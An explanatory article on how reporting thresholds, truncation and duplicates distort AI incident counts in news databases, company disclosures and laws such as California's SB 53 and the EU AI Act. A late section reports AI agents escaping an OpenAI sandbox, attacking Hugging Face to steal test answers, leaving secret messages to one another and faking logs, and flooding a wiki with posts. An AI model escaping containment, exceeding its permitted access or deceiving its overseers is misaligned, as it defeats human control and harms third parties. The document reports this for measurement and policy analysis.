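# How reporting thresholds and censoring distort measured AI incident rates

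## What an incident count measures and what it leaves out

An AI incident is an event that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm. Nobody keeps a complete register of such events. The available counts come from public databases built mostly on news articles, from disclosures by AI companies, and from reports that some companies must file by law. Two of the best-known databases are the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose human editors review submissions, and the OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), which finds and classifies news reports automatically. When *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared them, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and OECD AIM held 9,218. Both draw on much the same news, so most of that gap probably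 comes from how each database collects incidents and separates them from one another.

An incident count depends on how many people use AI and how much of the harm is reported, as well as on how dangerous AI is. The count can rise while AI use becomes safer, because more people use AI or journalists have started to pay attention, and it can fall while AI use becomes more dangerous if reporting drops off faster than harm grows. Chatbots and self-harm may be a case of growing harm alongside safer use. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimate that US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose by a factor of 1.7 between 2024 and 2025, while conversations in which users sought support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts tripled.

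### The count identity

Three quantities determine how many incidents a source will record on average:

expected recorded count = exposure × incident rate × reported share

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reported them. The reported share is the fraction of all incidents of a defined kind that a source records. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that raw AI incident counts mix these three factors together.

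Suppose that people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that 10 in every million lead to an incident, and that a database records 10% of incidents. There are 1,000 incidents that year, and the database records about 100 of them. The next year, the number of conversations doubles, the incident rate falls by 20% to 8 per million, and the share of incidents recorded rises by 20% to 12%. There are now 1,600 incidents, and the database records about 192. The recorded count has risen by 92% (2 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.92), even though a conversation is less likely to lead to an incident.

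An analyst who knows the exposure can remove part of the error by dividing the count by it. Recorded incidents per million conversations then fall by 4%, from 1.00 to 0.96, while the real rate falls by 20%. If the reported share had risen by 30%, the recorded rate would have risen by 4%. The count can also fall when the real rate rises. If exposure stays level while the rate rises by 25% and the reported share drops by 40%, the count falls by 25% (1 × 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75).

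The identity has a standard statistical form. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, model under-reported counts in two steps. The number of events varies randomly around a true mean, and each event then has some probability of being recorded. The recorded count therefore varies around the true mean multiplied by that probability. In the simplest version, where counts follow a Poisson distribution, the typical random variation is the square root of the expected count, which is 10 for an expected count of 100 and 2 for an expected count of 4. A rise from four incidents one month to six the next could therefore be due to chance alone.

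A larger difficulty is that the recorded count is the product of the true number of incidents and the share reported, so the count alone cannot show either one. Brennan and colleagues point out that the data are always consistent with every event having been reported. They are equally consistent with lower reporting rates. For example, 100 recorded incidents in 100 million conversations could reflect a true rate of 1 per million with full reporting or 100 per million with 1% reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) proves that, for incidents residents report, the number observed cannot by itself reveal the reporting rate, however long one observes. Separating the true rate from the reporting rate requires a second source, an audit of a sample, a defensible assumption or something else beyond the count. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting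 Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), for instance, treats the reported share as an unknown between 0 and 1 and estimates it using other variables that predict how complete reporting is.

A clean count by itself gives a lower bound on the true number of incidents, because the reported share cannot exceed 1. Mengesha and colleagues use both news databases in this way. A count is clean if each record stands for one real incident of the defined kind. Duplicates and false reports make a count unclean because they add records without adding incidents. In its 2001 guidelines on evaluating disease surveillance, CDC, the US public health agency, uses separate measures for missed cases and false reports. It calls the proportion of true cases that a system detects the system's sensitivity, which is the same as the reported share, and it separately measures the proportion of reported cases that are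 real. A count also needs a defined unit. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, counts a whole malware campaign as one record, whatever the number of victims.

### Truncation and censoring

Incident data can be incomplete in two easily confused ways. Under truncation, incidents outside some limit are absent from the data, and their number is unknown. Under censoring, the analyst knows that an incident exists, but knows only that its severity or date lies beyond some limit. *Robust Estimation of Loss Models for Truncated and Censored Severity Data* (Poudyal and Brazauskas, 2022) distinguishes the two by whether the data include the number of cases outside the limit.

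The table shows five invented incidents in which an AI billing system overcharged customers, as they would appear in data with a $10,000 limit.

| Incident | Actual loss | Truncated data | Censored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,000 | no entry | under $10,000 |
| B | $6,000 | no entry | under $10,000 |
| C | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| E | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
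| Incidents counted | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The censored data show that five incidents happened and that two were small. The truncated data include only the other three, so a reader cannot tell how many incidents, if any, fell below the limit. Truncation also raises the average loss from $72,600 over all five incidents to about $118,000 over the three that remain.

The same events can be censored for one party and truncated for another. Poudyal and Brazauskas explain that an insurer's own files show how many policies produced no payment, whereas data bought from a third party usually lack that number. People who study AI harms from outside are mostly in the buyer's position. News databases don't list the harms that no journalist covered, and legal registers don't list the events that fell short of the legal definition. Most AI incident data are therefore truncated, though people often call them censored.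 The same loose usage occurs outside AI, as when Brennan and colleagues write of a censoring process but mean events that were never recorded.

What an analyst has to assume depends on whether the data are censored or truncated. Censored data include the number of incidents, so the analyst has to estimate only the missing severities, whereas truncated data also require a model to estimate the number of incidents. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021), a study of bank losses, describes the usual approach, which assumes that losses below the reporting threshold follow the same distribution as those above it. Analysts cannot test that assumption using the recorded losses.

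Some entries in AI incident databases contain censored values. A record may show that a chatbot user was harmed while a lawsuit over the extent of the harm is still under way, or that a fraud took place at some unknown date before it was discovered. Epidemiologists use the term in the same way for dates, and *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* uses it to mean knowing that an event occurred without knowing exactly when.

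### Hard and soft thresholds

A reporting threshold is the severity or visibility below which a source does not record an incident. A threshold is hard when a rule fixes it. For example, regulations require a bank's internal data on operational losses (losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events) to include every loss above a minimum amount. With full compliance, the share of incidents reported under a hard threshold is the proportion severe enough to pass it. *Modeling operational risk data reported above a time-varying threshold* (2009) gives the expected number of recorded losses in a year as λ × (1 − F(L)), where λ is the expected number of all losses in that year, L is the threshold and F(L) is the proportion of losses below it. If 90% of losses are below the threshold, the reported share is 10%. Corrections for a severity cut-off start from this formula.

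A reporting threshold is soft when more severe incidents are more likely to be recorded. *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal* compares police activity with a log of 110 crashes kept by community recorders. The relevant pattern is that police attendance rose with severity. Police attended the crashes behind all 5 deaths, 45 of 62 severe injuries and 50 of 78 minor injuries, but only 11 of the 40 crashes without injury. Officers attended 46 of the 110 crashes, but only 23 appear in police files. The sample is small, and the exact percentages would not carry over to another country, let alone to AI.

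News coverage also has a soft threshold, which depends on more than severity. Casolino (2020), in *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, searched the archives of one American and three Italian newspapers, about 42 million records. The number of articles falls along a regular curve as the reported death toll rises, but foreign events with few deaths get fewer articles than the curve predicts, and the shortfall grows with distance from the newspaper's country. Because the study counts articles rather than events, some of the pattern may reflect how many articles each event attracts. The results still suggest that a harm reported in one place can go unreported in another.

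For AI, the share of harms that gets reported can differ by type of harm as well as by place. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, incident collections favour acute, legally visible and alarming events. Emotional dependency on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. The reported share of such harms may be close to zero even when the damage is serious.

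Many sources combine the two sorts of threshold. *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk* (de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues, 2003) studied two commercial databases of bank losses compiled from news reports, court filings and company filings. The databases included only losses above $1 million that had become public. Larger losses are more likely to become public, so the researchers modelled a second, unobserved threshold that varies from loss to loss. Correcting for this bias significantly reduced their estimate of the capital that banks need to hold, because the raw data contained too many very large losses. A news-based AI database closely resembles this case, but it usually lacks the dollar figure for each event that would be needed to estimate the second threshold.

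All of these thresholds truncate the data from below, so minor or inconspicuous harms are missing. Data can also be truncated in time, when recent harms are missing because nobody has reported them yet. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain that a sample limited to events completed by a certain date over-represents short delays. For example, a database read on 31 December contains only the December incidents that were reported within the month. Unless the analyst adjusts for this, the latest figures look artificially low, as *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* shows for infections. The size of the undercount depends on the kind of incident. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents in the AIID, and a median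 of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. A few very late reports can raise a mean, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

### When the reported share changes

If a source records 10% of incidents every year, its counts are ten times too low, but the trend is still correct because every year's count is reduced by the same factor. CDC accepts this reasoning for disease surveillance, where a system with low sensitivity can still be useful for monitoring trends as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. If the recorded share changes, the trend is wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the counts alone.

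The share of incidents that get reported can change even when the number of incidents doesn't. The CDC lists heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests and changes in how surveillance works as possible causes, and notes that investigators of an apparent outbreak often check for these first. Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, a new rule or a lawsuit rather than by more incidents. *Laboratory-based surveillance in Latin America* gives the example of a new vaccine, which can draw attention to the disease and so increase reports of it. That would hide some of the vaccine's benefit. A new AI safety rule could likewise increase reports of the harm it targets and hide some of the rule's benefit.

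Reporting can also decline over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings more reports to the AIID, but individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that under-reporting heavily dominates, which would mean that AIID counts understate the growth of harm. *Biosurveillance and early outbreak detection of rabies* treats a steady number of high-risk cases, combined with a rising percentage of them, as a sign that the disease is increasing while surveillance shrinks. The percentage helps because it accounts for the amount of surveillance, and news databases rarely offer an equivalent.

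The share of incidents that are counted can change while the reporting rule stays the same. If safety work makes typical incidents milder, fewer of them reach a fixed severity threshold, and the count falls even if incidents are as frequent as before. Inflation has the opposite effect on a threshold set in dollars, because the same damage costs more each year and more losses qualify.

Driverless cars allow a rare check on counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID), because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. From January 2019 to February 2025, Abraham and colleagues found between 0 and 4 AIID incidents a month, against 0 to 22 reported collisions. If the AIID had captured a steady share of collisions, the two series should have roughly risen and fallen together. Their correlation was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months produced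 no significant match. Some of that weakness is surely noise, since counts between 0 and 4 vary by chance even when the share is constant. The AIID series also includes a few incidents outside California and some involving cars under human supervision. The comparison therefore rules out monthly AIID counts as a substitute for the collision reports, but it does not prove that the share changed.

When a collection depends on a few contributors, one contributor's decision can change how many incidents it records. The largest block of records in *The Agent Incident Registry* comes from one independent research site. If that site stopped publishing, the count would drop even if AI agents behaved no differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* states that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence.

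### From a count to a rate

To estimate an incident rate, or to check a claim about one, an analyst works through these steps:

1. Define the incident, the unit of counting, the period and the exposure.
2. List each source's filters and thresholds, with the dates of any changes.
3. Estimate the reported share, as a range if necessary.
4. Correct for severity cut-offs, for incidents that no source recorded and for late reports, without correcting twice for the same gap.
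5. Divide by exposure that matches the incidents in place, period and type of system.
6. Work out how large a change in the reported share would be enough to produce the trend by itself, and judge whether a change of that size is plausible.

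## Finding the filters in news-based incident databases

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an AI harm appears in a public incident database only if it passes six filters: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope.

### One harm and six filters

One example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is hard to detect because each applicant sees only a refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many applications. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment may blame the bank's staff instead of its software. The bank may not keep the scores that would settle the question, and it has little reason to publish them. If a local newspaper reports the story, contributors to an English-language database may never see it.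 If they do submit it, editors may reject it if it shows a gap between postcodes but identifies no particular refusal.

The table gives invented pass rates for these loan refusals and for fatal crashes of driverless cars. The share left after each filter is the product of the pass rates up to that point.

| Filter | Loan refusals: pass rate | Loan refusals: share left | Fatal crashes: pass rate | Fatal crashes: share left |
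|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Attribution to AI | 50% | 30% | 95% | 95% |
| Recording | 70% | 21% | 100% | 95% |
| Disclosure | 40% | 8.4% | 95% | 90% |
| Capture | 50% | 4.2% | 90% | 81% |
| Scope | 90% | 3.8% | 100% | 81% |

Each filter stops at most 60% of the loan refusals that reach it, but the six together stop 96%. If a database held equal numbers of refusals and crashes, refusals would be more than 20 times as common as crashes in the real world.

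Each pass rate has to apply to the harms that passed the earlier filters. Multiplying average rates for all harms would usually underestimate the reported share, because harms that pass one filter tend to pass others. For example, a victim with money and good English is more likely both to trace a harm to AI and to interest a journalist in it. The multiplication also shows how much the count depends on any one filter. If newspapers took up unfair lending and the disclosure rate rose from 40% to 60%, the recorded count would rise by half with no change in what banks do.

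Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic and new harms to pass the filters most easily, especially when AI is plainly involved and the victims are vocal, well resourced and English-speaking. Examples include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States and a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. They give moderate odds to bias cases that reach the courts and harms that academic surveys uncover, and they expect slow, diffuse harms to poor or remote populations to hardly ever pass. These rankings are their judgement, and they give no measured pass rates.

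### How the databases work

Detection, attribution, recording and disclosure happen before a database is involved. Capture and scope depend on the database, and its operators often publish enough to show how both work. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows how they work for OECD AIM. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compare the AIID with AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), a public collection.

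| | AIID | OECD AIM | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | An alleged harm or near miss that implicates an AI system | An event or series of events in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | A sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
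| Sources | Mostly news, with some academic articles, legal filings and social media posts | News from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day | Mostly news and trade media |
| Who submits | Anyone; 123 named contributors so far, plus anonymous ones | Nobody; OECD was still developing open submissions in September 2025 | Anyone |
| Who reviews | Human editors | Language models | Human editors |
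| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 905 entries (May 2024) |

Differences in definition alone make the databases' sizes hard to compare. The AIID counts near misses as incidents. OECD AIM classes events that could plausibly have led to harm separately as hazards, which users can include or exclude. AIAAIC's definition requires publicity, so an unpublicized harm doesn't count as an incident. AIAAIC also covers controversies, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' images, and Agarwal and Nene point out that some of these would not qualify as incidents under other definitions.

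Atherton and McGregor's (2026) *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* sets out five tests that AIID editors apply. An incident must have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, a harm or credible near miss, and adequate evidence. An invented legal citation qualifies once a lawyer files it in court, but usually doesn't if someone catches it in a draft. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of people doesn't qualify unless it has serious consequences.

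The AIID's rule on near misses could affect trends. An event counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. When a manufacturer adds an automatic shut-off, the database will therefore stop counting some of its near misses, even if the underlying fault is as common as before.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on a small number of people to find incidents. According to its *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant assembled the early collection, starting from links that two other people had gathered and searching the first three pages of Google results for related stories. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of all AIID incidents by May 2024. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts. In *Cluster Analysis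 of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute the 2022 drop in AIID reports to limited data collection, not to fewer incidents.

OECD AIM relies on software instead of volunteers. Event Registry groups articles into events and tags each event by subject. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

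About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The OECD says in one place that around 10 a day are identified as incidents or hazards, and in another that the average is 30. Nearly all the events are irrelevant on either figure, so if the models wrongly accepted even 1% of the irrelevant ones, they would add about ten false records a day.

Both databases have changed their filters. OECD AIM switched from older machine-learning techniques to its current method in November 2024, and in September 2025 OECD was still reclassifying the earlier records. Until that work is complete, a trend that crosses November 2024 combines results from two different filters. The AI Incident Database describes its inclusion criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules.

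The AIID appears to have recently tightened its rule on harms spread across society. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues write in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the AIID chooses to index such harms, such as YouTube recommending election-fraud videos mostly to people who already doubted the result. The October 2026 edition of the guide tells editors to file aggregate findings as "issues", a separate class for risks and concerns, unless they can identify particular events. A count of societal harms could therefore fall even if the harms themselves haven't changed.

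### What counts as one incident

A single AIID entry can represent one victim or thousands. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, has one entry. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to choose between recording one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, so the scandal is hard to assign to a particular year's count.

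Editors sometimes have to group several events together because news reports often lack the details needed to separate them. News about an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, for example, covered more than a dozen fatal accidents together. For repeated failures that editors can tell apart, the AIID has a category called variants, meaning distinct events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms.

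Generative AI makes the problem larger. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to create a separate record for every image in a campaign, so an episode of this size may add only a few incidents to the AIID. They do allow separate entries for a campaign and an event within it if the event has its own date, victim or consequence, so one operation can appear more than once.

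OECD AIM is more likely to split one event into several. It adds new articles to an event for up to four days, and OECD warns that the system will probably misclassify later articles as separate events. News about a serious harm often continues for much longer, so a death in March, a lawsuit in June and a settlement the next year could become three incidents. A language model compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and can merge them, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many duplicates. AIID editors, by contrast, are supposed to attach a later lawsuit or regulator's notice to the original entry.

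Errors also arise when a database records composite stories as single events. A composite story is an article about a pattern, such as the tendency of chatbots to give bad advice about self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 OECD AIM entries for 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases remained.

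Their search of the AIID for the same year found only 12 matching entries, but a language model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two composite entries accounted for nearly all of these estimated harms, one of them about OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts. The AIID therefore had far fewer entries than estimated harms, while the other database had far more entries than individual cases.

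A database that overcounts some events can still undercount harm overall. The 77 entries overstate the three cases by a factor of about 26, but Mengesha and colleagues separately estimate that there were millions of harmful conversations that year. They conclude that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

That conclusion is weaker for harms that the news covers well. Suppose a database creates an average of 1.5 entries for each event it captures. With the invented pass rates above, its count would be about 6% of the true number of loan refusals, which is still a safe lower bound, but about 122% of the true number of fatal driverless-car crashes. An analyst who wants a lower bound for a heavily reported harm therefore has to remove duplicates first.

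*The Agent Incident Registry* handles duplicates more carefully. Its curators gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including the press, security advisories and court records, and merged them into 487 records. Only 184 of these involve harm to a real party. Most of the others are vulnerabilities that researchers reported or demonstrated before anyone was harmed. The counts don't measure how often agents fail, how risky a vendor is, or how well safety controls work. Vendors with good disclosure programmes are more visible, and people seldom report controls that worked.

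### What journalists choose to cover

Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of the coverage. He also said that closer media scrutiny explains part of the rise in reported incidents.

Language and geography are among the clearest filters. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* and noted that the reports behind them are almost exclusively in English. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the most common source was the *Guardian*, followed by *The Verge* and the *New York Times*. The United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC incidents and India for 2.3%. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in where companies deploy AI, but the counts cannot show how much. A few AIID contributors use translation tools to find stories in other languages, which should narrow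 the gap if the practice spreads.

Large technology companies developed or deployed the system in 35% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied. That share may partly reflect journalists' preference for stories about famous companies, but these companies' products also have the most users. In addition, more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton explained to Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate the platform's owner, Meta, but do not identify the tool that created the scam. A ranking of companies by incident count therefore partly measures how easy each one is to identify.

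Richards and colleagues point out that journalists also prefer surprising or controversial stories. What counts as surprising changes over time. Chen and colleagues, three students who published their analysis on the AIID's blog, grouped its news reports by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then declined, while stories about biased algorithms in policing, education and healthcare became more common. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, coverage moved towards generative AI. The students interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in journalists' focus, but their data consist of news stories, so they cannot rule out a decline in robot accidents.

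A similar problem affects the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which sorts OECD AIM's reports into 14 themes. The share of coverage is growing for some themes, shrinking for others and intermittent for the rest. A theme's share can shrink even as its incidents increase, if other themes grow faster.

Coverage can also decline as a harm becomes routine. Atherton warned in Booth's article against letting present harms become "background noise". A voice-cloning scam that would have made the news when the technology was new may now be too ordinary to report.

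The number of articles attached to each incident is an unreliable way to correct for media attention. It ranges from 1 to 58 in the data that Richards and colleagues used, and they advise against treating it as a measure of attention. A single contributor often supplies many of the articles for an incident, and one contributor said they stopped searching when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

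How much the databases' filters differ also depends on the subject. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* took 1,143 of its child-related incidents from OECD AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The ratio of OECD AIM to AIID records is about 24 to one in that collection, but about six to one in the full databases. The researchers removed duplicates, so their figures may not show everything each database held. Even so, the difference is a reason not to convert one database's counts into another's with a fixed multiplier.

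### Questions to ask before using the numbers

An analyst can find most of a database's filters by answering these questions:

- **What qualifies as an incident?** Check whether the count includes near misses, hazards, controversies or demonstrations that harmed nobody.
- **How many harms does one entry represent?** Read a random sample of entries on the harm in question, and note how many are duplicates, composite stories or cases with many victims.
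- **Who or what finds the reports?** A count that depends on a few volunteers, one website or one news service can change when they do.
- **Which languages and countries do the sources cover?** A worldwide claim needs more than English-language news.
- **When did the rules, software or staff change?** Find out whether the operators also reclassified older entries.
- **What does the date on an entry mean?** AIID editors use the date of the event if they can establish it, and fall back on the date of a lawsuit or article if they cannot.
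- **Is the database independent of the others in use?** MIT's AI Incident Tracker, for example, uses a language model to relabel AIID entries, so its charts cannot confirm a trend in the AIID.
- **Which filter is this harm most likely to fail?** Look for evidence that its pass rate has changed over the period.

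## Finding the thresholds in company disclosures and reporting laws

AI companies see many failures that never reach a journalist, so their disclosures and legally required reports could fill some of the gaps in news databases. These sources also have thresholds. Legislators set some of them in statutes, which anyone can check, and companies set the rest when they decide which events to call incidents and which incidents to publish.

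### What the laws require

The table covers four general AI reporting duties in the United States and the EU. Crash-reporting orders for driverless cars are separate and have much lower thresholds.

| Duty | What to report | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Critical safety incidents | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, only anonymised annual totals from 2027 |
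| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Serious incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authorities where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
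| RAISE Act, New York | Critical safety incidents, defined as in SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | New York State | 72 hours | First reports due in 2027 |

Two of these duties clearly apply now. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for general-purpose models. The RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Article 73 depends on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed those rules, so few reports under Article 73 are likely before they start.

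The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- **Catastrophic harm.** A single incident contributes to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
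- **Deception.** A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. Totals from the three states will therefore miss the same kinds of incidents, and agreement between them would do little to confirm that they are accurate.

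The EU's threshold is lower, since one death is enough to meet it, whatever the model was doing. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

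The next table applies both definitions to four invented events. The answers are a plain reading of the rules, not rulings by a regulator.

| Event | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Probably reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach |
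| An AI cyberattack causes $900 million in damage and no injuries | Not reportable, unless the model also deceived its developer | Probably reportable as serious harm to property |
| A chatbot makes a million users slightly more anxious | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

The last event shows a weakness in both systems. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of reporting criteria against ten AI incidents and found that harms that build up across many people are hard to catch when cases are assessed one at a time. SB 53 refers to a single incident and has no provision for adding related cases together. By contrast, EU financial rules require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause.

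Reporting thresholds can also be vague. Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no measurable test for "serious harm" to health, or for whether an event breaches a law on fundamental rights. Two companies could therefore apply the same EU rule and report different shares of the same events.

Further rules will limit which incidents any public total counts. California must publish its first annual total by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, limits that total to incidents the emergency office has reviewed. It also allows the office to let developers comply through an equivalent federal rule, even one under which California receives no reports. If a large developer did so, the state's total could drop even though incidents continued as before.

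The European Commission's *Article 73* requires makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so a death caused by a faulty diagnostic system would not appear in the totals reported under it. Comparisons between countries also need care because, under draft guidance that the law firm Freshfields describes, a provider that cannot tell exactly where an incident happened reports it where the deployer does business.

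### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with their safety filters switched off. During the testing, AI agents built on those models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test, according to Mission Local.

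Jonathan Snow, an official at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

Arnold and Llerena had already worked through the definition in July. Nobody had been hurt, and the losses were far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They found each of its three conditions uncertain.

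The first condition is that the models deceived OpenAI. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so this condition now looks easier to meet.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena lean toward thinking the exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording of the statute better.

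The hardest condition to meet is that the incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Stealing test answers is far less harmful than killing 50 people, though the same skills could do more damage elsewhere. The officials' answer was therefore defensible, but another official could decide a similar case differently. A threshold that looks fixed in the statute can depend on judgment in practice.

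*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, states that OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach. The closest category in the EU code appears to be serious cybersecurity breaches, which have a five-day reporting deadline. Because these reports go to the authorities and not the public, outsiders cannot check which category OpenAI used or what it disclosed. The breach is therefore missing from California's total but presumably counted in a European total that nobody outside government can see.

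Other companies' disclosures soon followed. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none. Within days Meta had disclosed a breakout of its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. At least part of this run of disclosures looks like stimulated reporting, so it does not show that breakouts had become more common.

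### The wiki episode and OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI's agents also wrote about 18,000 posts to a disused German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI classed this as misalignment, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, rather than a security incident. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach with a standard security response, which includes dealing with the victim. Because it classed the wiki posts as misalignment, it treated them as a research finding similar to others it had already shared. The public learned of them only through Reuters, which reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks.

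The Next Web observes that the episode does not fit neatly into any category of the EU code, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it either. Nobody was injured, and the value of the damage to an abandoned website is unclear. An analyst cannot rely on either system to count uncontrolled behaviour by AI agents, because both focus mainly on harm.

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a disclosure process of its own, which Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

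- **Ready for disclosure:** OpenAI publishes the case within six business days.
- **Minor investigation:** OpenAI publishes it within 12 business days.
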